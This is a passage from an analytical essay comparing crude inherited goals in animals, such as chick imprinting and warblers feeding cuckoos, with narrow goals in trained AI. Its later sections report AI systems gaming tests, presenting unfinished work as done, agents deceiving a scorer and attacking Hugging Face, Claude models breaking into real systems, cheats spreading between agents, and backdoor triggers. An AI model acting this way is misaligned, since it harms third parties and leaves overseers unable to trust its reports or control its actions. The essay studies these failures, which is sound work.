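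Genes might get around this obstacle if a concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. For instance, the representation of people might always lie in the same position relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes. Turner replies that people blind from birth have very differently organised brains, yet they still care about other people. A circuit wired to the concept's usual location would miss it in their brains.

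Many people's fear of death may not count against Turner's argument, because the fear may not need a circuit of its own. A person who wants almost anything can work out that dying would prevent it. Turner first put the chance that genes can reach several such concepts below 4%, then raised it to 8%, and later lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's old criticism of Lorenz, who had treated a chick's pecking as innate. Lehrman objected that the movements develop inside the egg, and that calling them innate doesn't explain how that happens. Nobody has tested Turner's argument directly, so his percentages are personal estimates.

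### Eating before understanding

Even if genes could reach a learned concept, an animal would first need a brain capable of forming it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a squirrel storing nuts for the winter. A squirrel that did this because it wanted descendants would need to understand how winter, eating and mating are connected. But its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could have understood this. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, so the urge spread.

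The supplement explains the human taste for sugar in the same way. To make our ancestors want nutrition itself, selection would have had to produce genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and for connecting this knowledge to appetite. Each would have been of little use without the others. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was much easier, and sweet foods were usually nutritious where our ancestors lived.

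This explains why the cue came first, but not why people who understand nutrition still crave sugar. One possible reason, based on Turner's argument, is that selection can't easily transfer the reward from a taste to a concept with no fixed place in the brain. Another is that selection has had too little time, since modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old and sugar has been cheap for a tiny part of that. As with the dunnock that accepts spotted eggs, it is hard to tell a lasting constraint from evolutionary lag.

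The link between taste and reward is also less rigid than the squirrel story suggests. A rat that falls ill after eating sucrose pellets comes to dislike them. But nausea is another built-in signal, so the rat has used one cue to correct another, without any idea of what is good for it.

### Picking out a concept by example

Some critics replied to Turner that genes don't need to specify where in the brain a concept is. One gave a deliberately silly example in which a genome somehow encodes ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had learned about the world, a built-in process could run through the pictures and attach value to whichever neuron responded most strongly. This would find the tree concept wherever it had formed. A similar process could pick out death as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to do anything.

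The method depends heavily on the examples. A brain might have one neuron that responds to trees and another that responds to green things. If all ten pictures show leafy trees, both neurons might respond at 0.9 every time, and the process could attach value to either. If one picture instead shows a bare tree in winter, the green neuron doesn't respond to it and its average falls to 0.81, so the process attaches value to the tree neuron. Selection would favour including the winter tree only if confusing trees with green things had left the animal's ancestors with fewer offspring. Examples don't determine the response to cases they don't cover, which is also how peak shift arises.

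Turner accepted that such schemes are possible in theory, but compared them to proposals for aligning AI that sound plausible until someone tries them. He thought that concepts such as illness and unconsciousness are as hard for genes to access as death.

A second reply seems stronger. Animals had systems for regulating hunger, fear and body chemistry long before they had large brains, and the newer parts of the brain learn to predict the signals from these older systems. Someone who sees a threatening stranger with a weapon feels afraid, and the brain learns to connect the concept of an armed stranger with fear, so genes don't have to find that concept. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he wanted evidence that it works for abstract concepts. Even if it does, the learned desire depends on a bodily signal, and something that produces the signal without the usual benefit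 could exploit that desire.

### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people inherit more of their values than Turner's account allows. His evidence is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

A 2015 analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller cites about 0.4 for political values, and lists moral attitudes, religious belief and vegetarianism as partly heritable. He also points out that the heritability of some traits rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. If genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, he would expect heritability to fall with age.

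Miller also thinks Turner misunderstands evolution. Genes don't have to locate a heart to improve it, because variants that happen to build a better heart spread. Miller sees no reason values should be different.

Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on the theory Miller was criticising, replied that he too would guess genes explain about half the variation in a typical value. He thinks the argument limits how genes can influence values, not how much. One of Miller's examples supports this. Voter turnout is heritable, but nobody voted for most of human evolution, so genes can't have evolved to make people value voting. They presumably affect something more general, such as sociability, which makes voting more likely in a society that has elections. Heritability could also rise with age because adults are freer than children to seek out ideas and company that suit their temperament.

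Miller's evidence is a good reason to doubt that everyone inherits the same handful of drives. It doesn't show that any inherited drive is aimed at a concept, because crude preferences can be heritable too. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds chose between a stuffed hen and a scrambled one. In the first five minutes, the chicks generally preferred the stuffed hen, and the breeds did not differ significantly. Over the whole test, the Polverara chicks differed from the other two breeds. The chicks had inherited different versions of an attraction to roughly hen-shaped things.

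### What a newly hatched chick approaches

That attraction is the first stage of filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns what its mother looks like and then follows her. Imprinting is probably the best-understood case in which a simple inherited cue leads to a detailed learned target.

Imprinting is best known from Lorenz's geese. According to *Attraction to Motion* (2005), goslings from an incubator became attached to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching. Goslings that first saw Lorenz, or more precisely his boots, followed him.

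Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested what kind of movement attracts chicks that have never seen anything. They hatched 765 chicks in darkness and gave each one a single six-minute choice between two animations made of 13 points of light. In one animation, the points marked the joints of a walking hen. The chicks preferred the walking hen to points that moved at random and to a rigid hen shape that rotated. But they did not prefer it to a walking cat, or to a scrambled version in which each point moved as before from a different starting position. The chicks seem to be attracted to the way vertebrates move, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while others don't.

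Chicks have other built-in preferences of this kind. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) found that newly hatched chicks approach red things and large things. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews evidence that they are also drawn to the features of a head and neck, although a stuffed duck or polecat attracts them as much as a hen does. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* describes the original evidence for the role of the head as mostly indirect.

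These cues are all crude enough that a predator can satisfy them, but a chick is much more likely to hatch beside a hen than beside a cat. Vallortigara and colleagues favour a two-system account, in which the built-in preference directs the chick's attention to the right sort of object and a separate system learns the details.

### How learning fills in the mother

Brain damage provides evidence that the two systems are separate. In experiments McCabe describes, researchers destroyed a region of the chick's forebrain that is essential for imprinting. Chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, but those that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl lost only part of theirs, presumably because the built-in attraction to a hen-like shape remained.

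To learn what the hen looks like, a chick also has to combine views of her from different sides. Chicks seem to seek out these views. In one experiment, chicks saw either a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see one of the two colours. After 15 minutes with the first object, they pressed to see the new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. This brief preference for novelty could lead a chick to look at its mother from several sides before it settles on her. Chicks also tend to treat two sights as the same thing if the sights alternate every few seconds, as views of a moving hen do, but not if they alternate every half hour.

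The most precise evidence comes from raising chicks in chambers where researchers control everything the birds see. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised each chick for a week with a single virtual object that rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. The object had realistic colour and shading for 11 chicks and was a line drawing for 12. In the second week, each chick had 168 trials in which one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and another showed an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar object always appeared at the angle the chick was used to, so a chick that only matched images would have chosen wrongly.

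All 11 chicks raised with the realistic object preferred it to the unfamiliar object. As a group, the 12 chicks raised with a line drawing performed no better than chance, even after more than 100 hours with it. Only four of them beat chance individually, and those four did much worse than the chicks raised with the realistic object. Yet the chicks raised with a drawing had imprinted on it, since they spent most of the first week close to it.

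The chicks raised with drawings were less attached to them, which might have explained the result, so Wood and Wood ran another experiment with flat red shapes that were either filled in or outlined. This time both groups were equally attached. Eight of 12 chicks raised with filled shapes preferred them to new shapes, compared with one of 10 raised with outlines. The comparison isn't perfect, because the data for the filled and realistic objects came from earlier studies. The chicks raised with drawings may also have noticed that the new object was different and accepted it anyway. In that case, they had acquired a cruder goal than the other chicks, although they had started with the same built-in preferences.

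A chick needs little experience if it is the right kind. In an earlier experiment, described in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015), ten chicks saw only three different images of an object. They later preferred that object, shown mostly from unfamiliar angles, in 59% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The detail in the learned target probably doesn't have to come from genes. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of such a chamber and recorded 10,000 images of what a chick might see while moving around each version. Artificial networks that started with random connections learned from these images to recognise the object from new angles, as real chicks had. The networks formed no attachment to the object,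 however, and the chick's attachment still has to begin with something built in.

### When the first moving thing is not the mother

Imprinting works much as Turner's critics suggested. Genes supply a rough test for the right kind of object, and the chick learns to recognize an object that passes and becomes attached to it. Turner's supporters point out that the test uses only direct sensory cues, so the genes still don't access a learned concept. Both sides can be right. The genes supply only a crude cue, but a chick raised by a hen becomes attached to that particular hen, and a dummy with a few of her features would no longer be enough.

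Goslings with the same genes can attach to their mother or to a pair of boots, depending on their surroundings. Such a mistake is partly reversible. McCabe reports that prolonged exposure to a second object can reverse a chick's preference, but that the chick later tends to return to the first. Imprinting also makes the bird avoid unfamiliar objects, so it is less likely to discover a better one.

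The same reasoning explains why a chick can safely learn what its mother looks like, while a reed warbler may do better not to learn what its young look like. The first large animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother, but in a bad year the first brood a warbler sees has perhaps a one in five chance of being a cuckoo.

Humans may acquire some of their attachments in a similar way. Zador notes that babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight. He adds that each individual still has to learn particular faces. If a child's love for a parent begins with a preference for anything face-like, then a very simple cue can lead to a goal that no such cue would satisfy.

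A crude built-in cue is therefore weak evidence that an animal's adult goals will be crude. Seitz's cichlid courted a silvery ball only because it had grown up alone. Dummy experiments on newly hatched or isolated animals mostly measure the starting cue. Where learning normally adds detail, they make experienced adults seem easier to fool than they are. They are a better guide to goals such as the warbler's feeding of its chicks, where experience would often teach the animal the wrong thing.

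## Narrow targets in trained AI systems

Researchers who train an AI system have an advantage over ethologists because they can list the situations in which the system earned a reward, whereas nobody knows which objects the ancestors of gull chicks had to avoid pecking. They can then build a new situation that separates the reward from the features that used to accompany it. The best-known tests like this are several years old and used game-playing systems. Most of the evidence about today's language models dates from 2026.

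### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but didn't pursue the intended goal.

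Nothing in the agent's training required it to tell a coin from anything else. Like the imaginary kimu that climbed hills to see the sunrise, it is better described by what it responded to than as a coin-seeker that failed to recognise a coin away from the end wall. Langosco and colleagues considered whether it was heading for the tall wall behind the coin, but further experiments suggested that it was simply moving right. The part of the system that estimated future reward had learned a different proxy from the part that chose the moves, so even this small agent had no single target.

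Another of their tests closely resembles Tinbergen's work with sticklebacks. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. The agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need comes from the same experiments.

A success rate alone can make this kind of failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which an agent trained in the usual way picked up the displaced coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent picked it up in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level.

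The failure was also easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much more likely to go for the coin if they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Suppose an agent ignores the coin, always reaches the end, and hits a displaced coin by accident 55.5% of the time. Its average reward in training is then

(0.98 × 10) + (0.02 × 0.555 × 10) = 9.8 + 0.11 = 9.91

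A perfect coin-seeker would earn a reward of 10, so a difference of less than 1% was enough to change what the agent pursued. The same kind of network could learn either target, so the training levels, rather than the network's capacity, determined which one it learned.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar fix. If the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with cheese always in the top right corner, it kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training prevented this only when the area was quite large.

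These fixes work only if someone already suspects which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests an alternative that favours training levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible. In the two cheese-finding tasks, every training method did well on levels where the cheese and its proxy coincided. Agents with the wrong goal would therefore have passed ordinary testing too.

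### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet lost to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

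KataGo was almost certainly trying to win these games. It chooses moves by looking ahead and estimating its chance of winning, and here the estimate was badly wrong. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to notice. They also found that attackers won less often when KataGo looked further ahead, as expected if its problem was misjudging the position. The Go result is therefore a case of poor recognition and provides little evidence about crude goals.

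KataGo's losses weaken the hope that greater capability will correct poor recognition. Wang and colleagues' program still won 72% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. KataGo became superhuman by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it learned from this a way of judging groups of stones that happens to fail on rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time training a new attacker against the improved program.

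| Defence | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training games | Attacker won 56% of games, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions a move |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | Attacker won 81%, with KataGo examining 512 positions a move |
| Replacing the type of neural network | Ring attacks still beat it |

After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against, but it had not learned a general rule about rings. To a human player, the new attacks were slight variations on the old one. The contest resembles the arms race between cuckoos and hosts, except that the attackers needed much less training than the defender.

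### Reward hacking

The closest match to a supernormal stimulus is an input optimised to get the highest possible score from a trained network. AI companies often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimised answers to score highly on a small model. At first, both models' scores rose. With further optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell, so the answers had become something like the red rod. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation, which gives the refinement view some support.

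A language model trained this way does not necessarily pursue a high score. But models sometimes pass a test without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes (2025) found reward hacking in about 30% of attempts by OpenAI's o3 at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In the research tasks, o3 could see how its work would be scored, which may explain much of the difference.

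On tasks that are hard to check, AI systems often reward hack by exaggerating what they have done. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience of giving long, difficult projects to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, skipped the parts they were most likely to get wrong, and presented the work as finished. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. Since they could tell finished work from unfinished work when asked, a failure to recognize the difference is unlikely to explain their behavior.

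The essay calls this "apparent-success-seeking", but its author doubts that the models have a single goal of looking successful. He thinks most of the behaviour comes from a disorderly mix of habits that did well in training. If so, the models are more like a creature with many crude goals than one with a single crude goal. This is one person's judgement, based on unusually demanding use of the models. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year.

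### OpenAI's agents and their scorer

The largest known case of reward hacking took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Many of the agents had mistakenly received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

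METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents took part in the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an AI system read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system found that 97 of them showed interest in the program that would score the test, or in gaining access to it. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

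The agents expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly, and together they put enormous effort into deceiving that scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed without the deception.

The agents' target looks crude in one respect, because a faked success would have satisfied it. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of it, so a misunderstanding of the task does not explain the attack. Like people who understand why they crave sugar but still crave it, the agents could describe how the proxy differed from its purpose but still pursued the proxy.

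However, the agents pursued more than a passing score. Some ran experiments for the group even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. In 21 of the 100 cases, the AI system identified helping other agents as one of the reasons for joining.

### Claude models that ignored the evidence

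In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Each model was looking for a hidden piece of text. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. It did find recklessness (models kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm) and biased reasoning (they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing).

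Anthropic then ran the kind of experiment that would help explain the warbler's behavior. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through an incident in which it had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. They changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

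A simple rule shows what this implies. Let r be the probability that the target is real, H the weight a system gives to harming a real target, and G the weight it gives to finishing the task. It continues if

G > rH

If H were ten times G, the system would stop as soon as r exceeded 10%. A system that stops only when r is close to 1 must have an H barely larger than G. On this reading, Mythos 5 gave real harm only slightly more weight than the exercise.

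The other explanation is that the model kept its estimate of r too low. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history of the task were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. The model could recognise the evidence, but was worse at it when doing so would have meant stopping. This has no parallel in the warbler's case, and it makes a crude goal harder to distinguish from poor recognition, because the goal may be distorting the recognition.

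Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was dealing with a real company but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its target therefore included some regard for permission, although it had failed to check whether it had permission.

Anthropic also simulated the problem in an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the 30% rate may be weak evidence of how they would treat real targets.

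### Cheating that spreads between agents

The incidents show what agents did in unusual circumstances, but not which features of those circumstances mattered. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) changed such features one at a time, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that cheated the test.

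Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 33% of the time in the first round of teamwork, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

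Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had an even larger effect. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by how many accepted cheats they could see in the team's record.

| OpenAI model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The word "accepted" looks a little like a sign stimulus, since the label changed the agents' behaviour while the rule against cheating stayed the same. But a label from the team's own system is also evidence of what the people in charge will tolerate, and agents often cited it in their reasoning as a reason to copy. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Copying remained common, perhaps because the cheat also showed agents how to pass. In another experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing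 a cheat that a reviewer had nearly always rejected.

Telling the agents that the test was faulty comes close to showing an animal its mistake. It cut copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more. With one cheat in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. An agent determined to pass the test at any cost would have ignored the warnings, so these agents' conduct seems to depend on several cues, some encouraging cheating and others discouraging it.

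Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Still, a capable model can evidently have a target that cheating on this test does not satisfy.

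### Narrow training with broad effects

A fault trained into a model on one kind of task can spread to unrelated tasks, which should not happen if training gives models only crude goals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which requests for code were answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans.

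The same insecure code did not make the model hostile when the requests in the training examples explained that it was for a class on computer security, so the effect did not come from the code alone. The training therefore seems to have changed something as general as the model's willingness to harm the person it is answering. This disposition is bad but not crude, since no short list of cues would capture all the answers it affected.

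A broad disposition can still have a simple trigger. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The resulting model seemed normal without the marker, but gave hostile answers when it was present, even on unrelated subjects. Similarly, a glass rod can set off the whole act of laying eggs in a female stickleback, although her response is far more stereotyped than a model's.

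Vaid's experiments show that some faults spread less far. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The experiments did not change the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which may be why the habit faded so easily.

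### Does greater capability make a wrong target worse?

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this should not reassure anyone about more capable systems. In their mathematical model, a designer gives an agent a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent picks the course of action that scores best on the proxy. An agent that acts at random does little harm because it lacks the skill to bring about an extreme outcome, but one that understands its surroundings perfectly can do enormous harm by maximising a score unrelated to what the designer wants.

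For the proxy to be safe at that level of skill, the designer would have to supply many bits of information about what they want, and Marklund and colleagues think the number is impractically large. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can make even an imperfect proxy useful. Their theorems are about an agent that steadily maximises one fixed score. That description does not fit OpenAI's agents well, because some of them risked their own scores to help the group.

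Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how consistent real models' errors are. Their measure, incoherence, is the share of a model's total error (bias² + variance) that comes from variance, the part that changes between attempts. They had several 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, attempt each question at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes, such as one about how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the software repairs, they recorded which checks each attempt passed and measured how far it fell short of passing them all.

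The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, because harder questions take longer, and difficulty might have explained why longer work brought more incoherent errors. The longer attempts were still clearly more incoherent, though hardly less accurate. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.12, incoherence is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and incoherence to 0.03/0.07, or about 0.43. An agent acting in the world can seldom average attempts, since it can't take an action back and try again.

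Size had a less consistent effect in Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, where larger versions were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target before they could reach it reliably. A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo shows the opposite pattern, because it reliably pursues the wrong target.

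*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects that the smaller networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. Its main complaint concerns the definition of incoherence. Consider a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its bias² is 10⁻¹², so its incoherence is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000000000001) = 0.999999999

This model is almost never wrong, yet its incoherence is close to the maximum. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has a variance of 0, and so an incoherence of 0. High incoherence is therefore not evidence that a model is incapable of pursuing a goal.

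Each run of Anthropic's simulated exercise can be scored 1 if the model takes a severely harmful action and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right result. If the model does harm with probability p, its average score is p, so bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p. Incoherence, the share of that total that comes from variance, is therefore p(1 − p)/p, which equals 1 − p.

| Model | Rate of harmful action (p) | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
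|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |

The newer models count as much more incoherent only because they do harm less often. The measure is more informative when two models have the same total error. One model might fail the same 3 of 10 questions on every attempt, with an incoherence of 0, while another fails each of the 10 questions on 30% of attempts, with an incoherence of 0.7. The first model has a fixed weakness that an attacker could rely on.

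A reply from the paper's team accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that "coherence" had been a confusing word for how similar a model's errors are from one attempt to the next, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". In their summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and they regard the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

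The study also leaves out the kind of error most relevant to proxies. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far a model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what people intended. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they believe the gap between objective and intention was negligible. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, this gap will become the main source of error as models improve and the other errors shrink. Training a model on tests like Vaid's, which can be passed only by cheating, would create such a gap.

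## Where the comparison between evolution and AI training fails

The argument from warblers to AI systems assumes that training resembles natural selection in whatever way made animals' goals crude. The two processes differ in many ways, and people who worry about AI disagree with their critics about which differences matter. A little arithmetic helps identify the ones that do.

### Weighing an analogy

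Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Natural selection gave many skilled animals crude goals. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this evidence supports the hypothesis that training usually gives capable AI systems crude goals. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Someone who thinks the hypothesis 25% likely starts with odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying these odds by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 3, or 50%. A ratio of 1.2 gives only 1.2 to 3, or about 29%.

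The size of the ratio depends on why animals have crude ends. The main reason might be a tendency common to every process that shapes a mind from outside. In that case, if training didn't produce crude ends, the tendency would probably be weak, and we would expect fewer crude ends in animals too. Using made-up numbers, suppose the probability that animals have crude ends is 90% if training produces them and 30% if it doesn't. The ratio is then 0.9/0.3 = 3. But if the main reason is peculiar to evolution, such as the small size of a genome, animals would probably have crude ends whether or not training produces them. If the probabilities are then 90% and 75%, the ratio is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2.

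A difference between evolution and training lowers the likelihood ratio only if it helped make animals' goals crude. The ratio stays above 1 because both processes share at least one probable cause of that crudeness, which is that a limited set of examples leaves open how to respond to anything else. Small networks came to prefer exaggerated cues under both simulated selection and training.

### Concepts before goals

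A language model usually learns in two stages. It first learns to predict text, most of it by humans, and its developers then train it to behave as they want. In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the model therefore learns concepts before it is trained toward goals, whereas animals acquired their goals first. Natural selection could not have given humans the goal of genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes), because until recently no human had the concept. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean in the first stage, before anyone rewards it for them. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand such a concept without caring about it, but he thinks the concept is more likely to shape what the system cares about if the system learns it this early.

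This difference probably shrinks the ratio more than any other. If genes can't attach a desire to a learned concept because they can't predict where in the brain it will form, that would explain much of the crudeness in animals. Training, by contrast, adjusts every connection that affects an answer, so it can strengthen a concept's influence without anyone knowing where in the network the concept lies.

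Training can also give much more detailed feedback. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, puts this argument in the optimist's mouth. Evolution only registers which genes become more common, so almost any drive that had this effect in the ancestral environment could spread. Developers can specify the response they want in billions of cases. When they later reward a model for good answers, they often add a penalty for moving away from what it learned from human text. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

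D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is how often the retrained model gives the answer x, and q(x) is how often the original model does. Suppose the retrained model gives a certain answer half the time. If the original gave it a quarter of the time, the answer adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, to the total. If the original gave it one time in a million, it adds 0.5 × ln 500,000, or about 6.6. An answer that the original model almost never gave therefore needs a much larger reward to outweigh its penalty.

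The pessimist replies that a model trained on human approval has learned to seem good, and that the optimist can't tell the difference from outside. This is a strong objection because the graders in the second stage can be much cruder than the model's concepts. A rater who likes flattery will reward it, and a program that grades code with a faulty test will reward any code that passes. A model can therefore learn to cheat even if it can tell cheating from honest work. The Claude models that presented unfinished projects as complete, for example, usually admitted it when asked. Concepts learned early make a rich goal available, but the grading still affects whether the model acquires it. The optimist also assumes that the second stage is a small adjustment, so the argument weakens as developers rely more on rewards to teach new skills.

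In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that love and friendship evolved because our ancestors had to cooperate and compete in small groups and find mates, whereas AI systems learn by imitating text and solving artificial problems. If they are right, training may fail to produce some of the better human motives as well as some of the crude ones.

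### Pope's argument about levels

Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training directly changes the network that will do the work. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the best-known argument from this difference. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable in many fields and the methods that kept them safe stop working. People who expect one often cite humans, who went from stone tools to rockets in very little evolutionary time without making fitness their goal.

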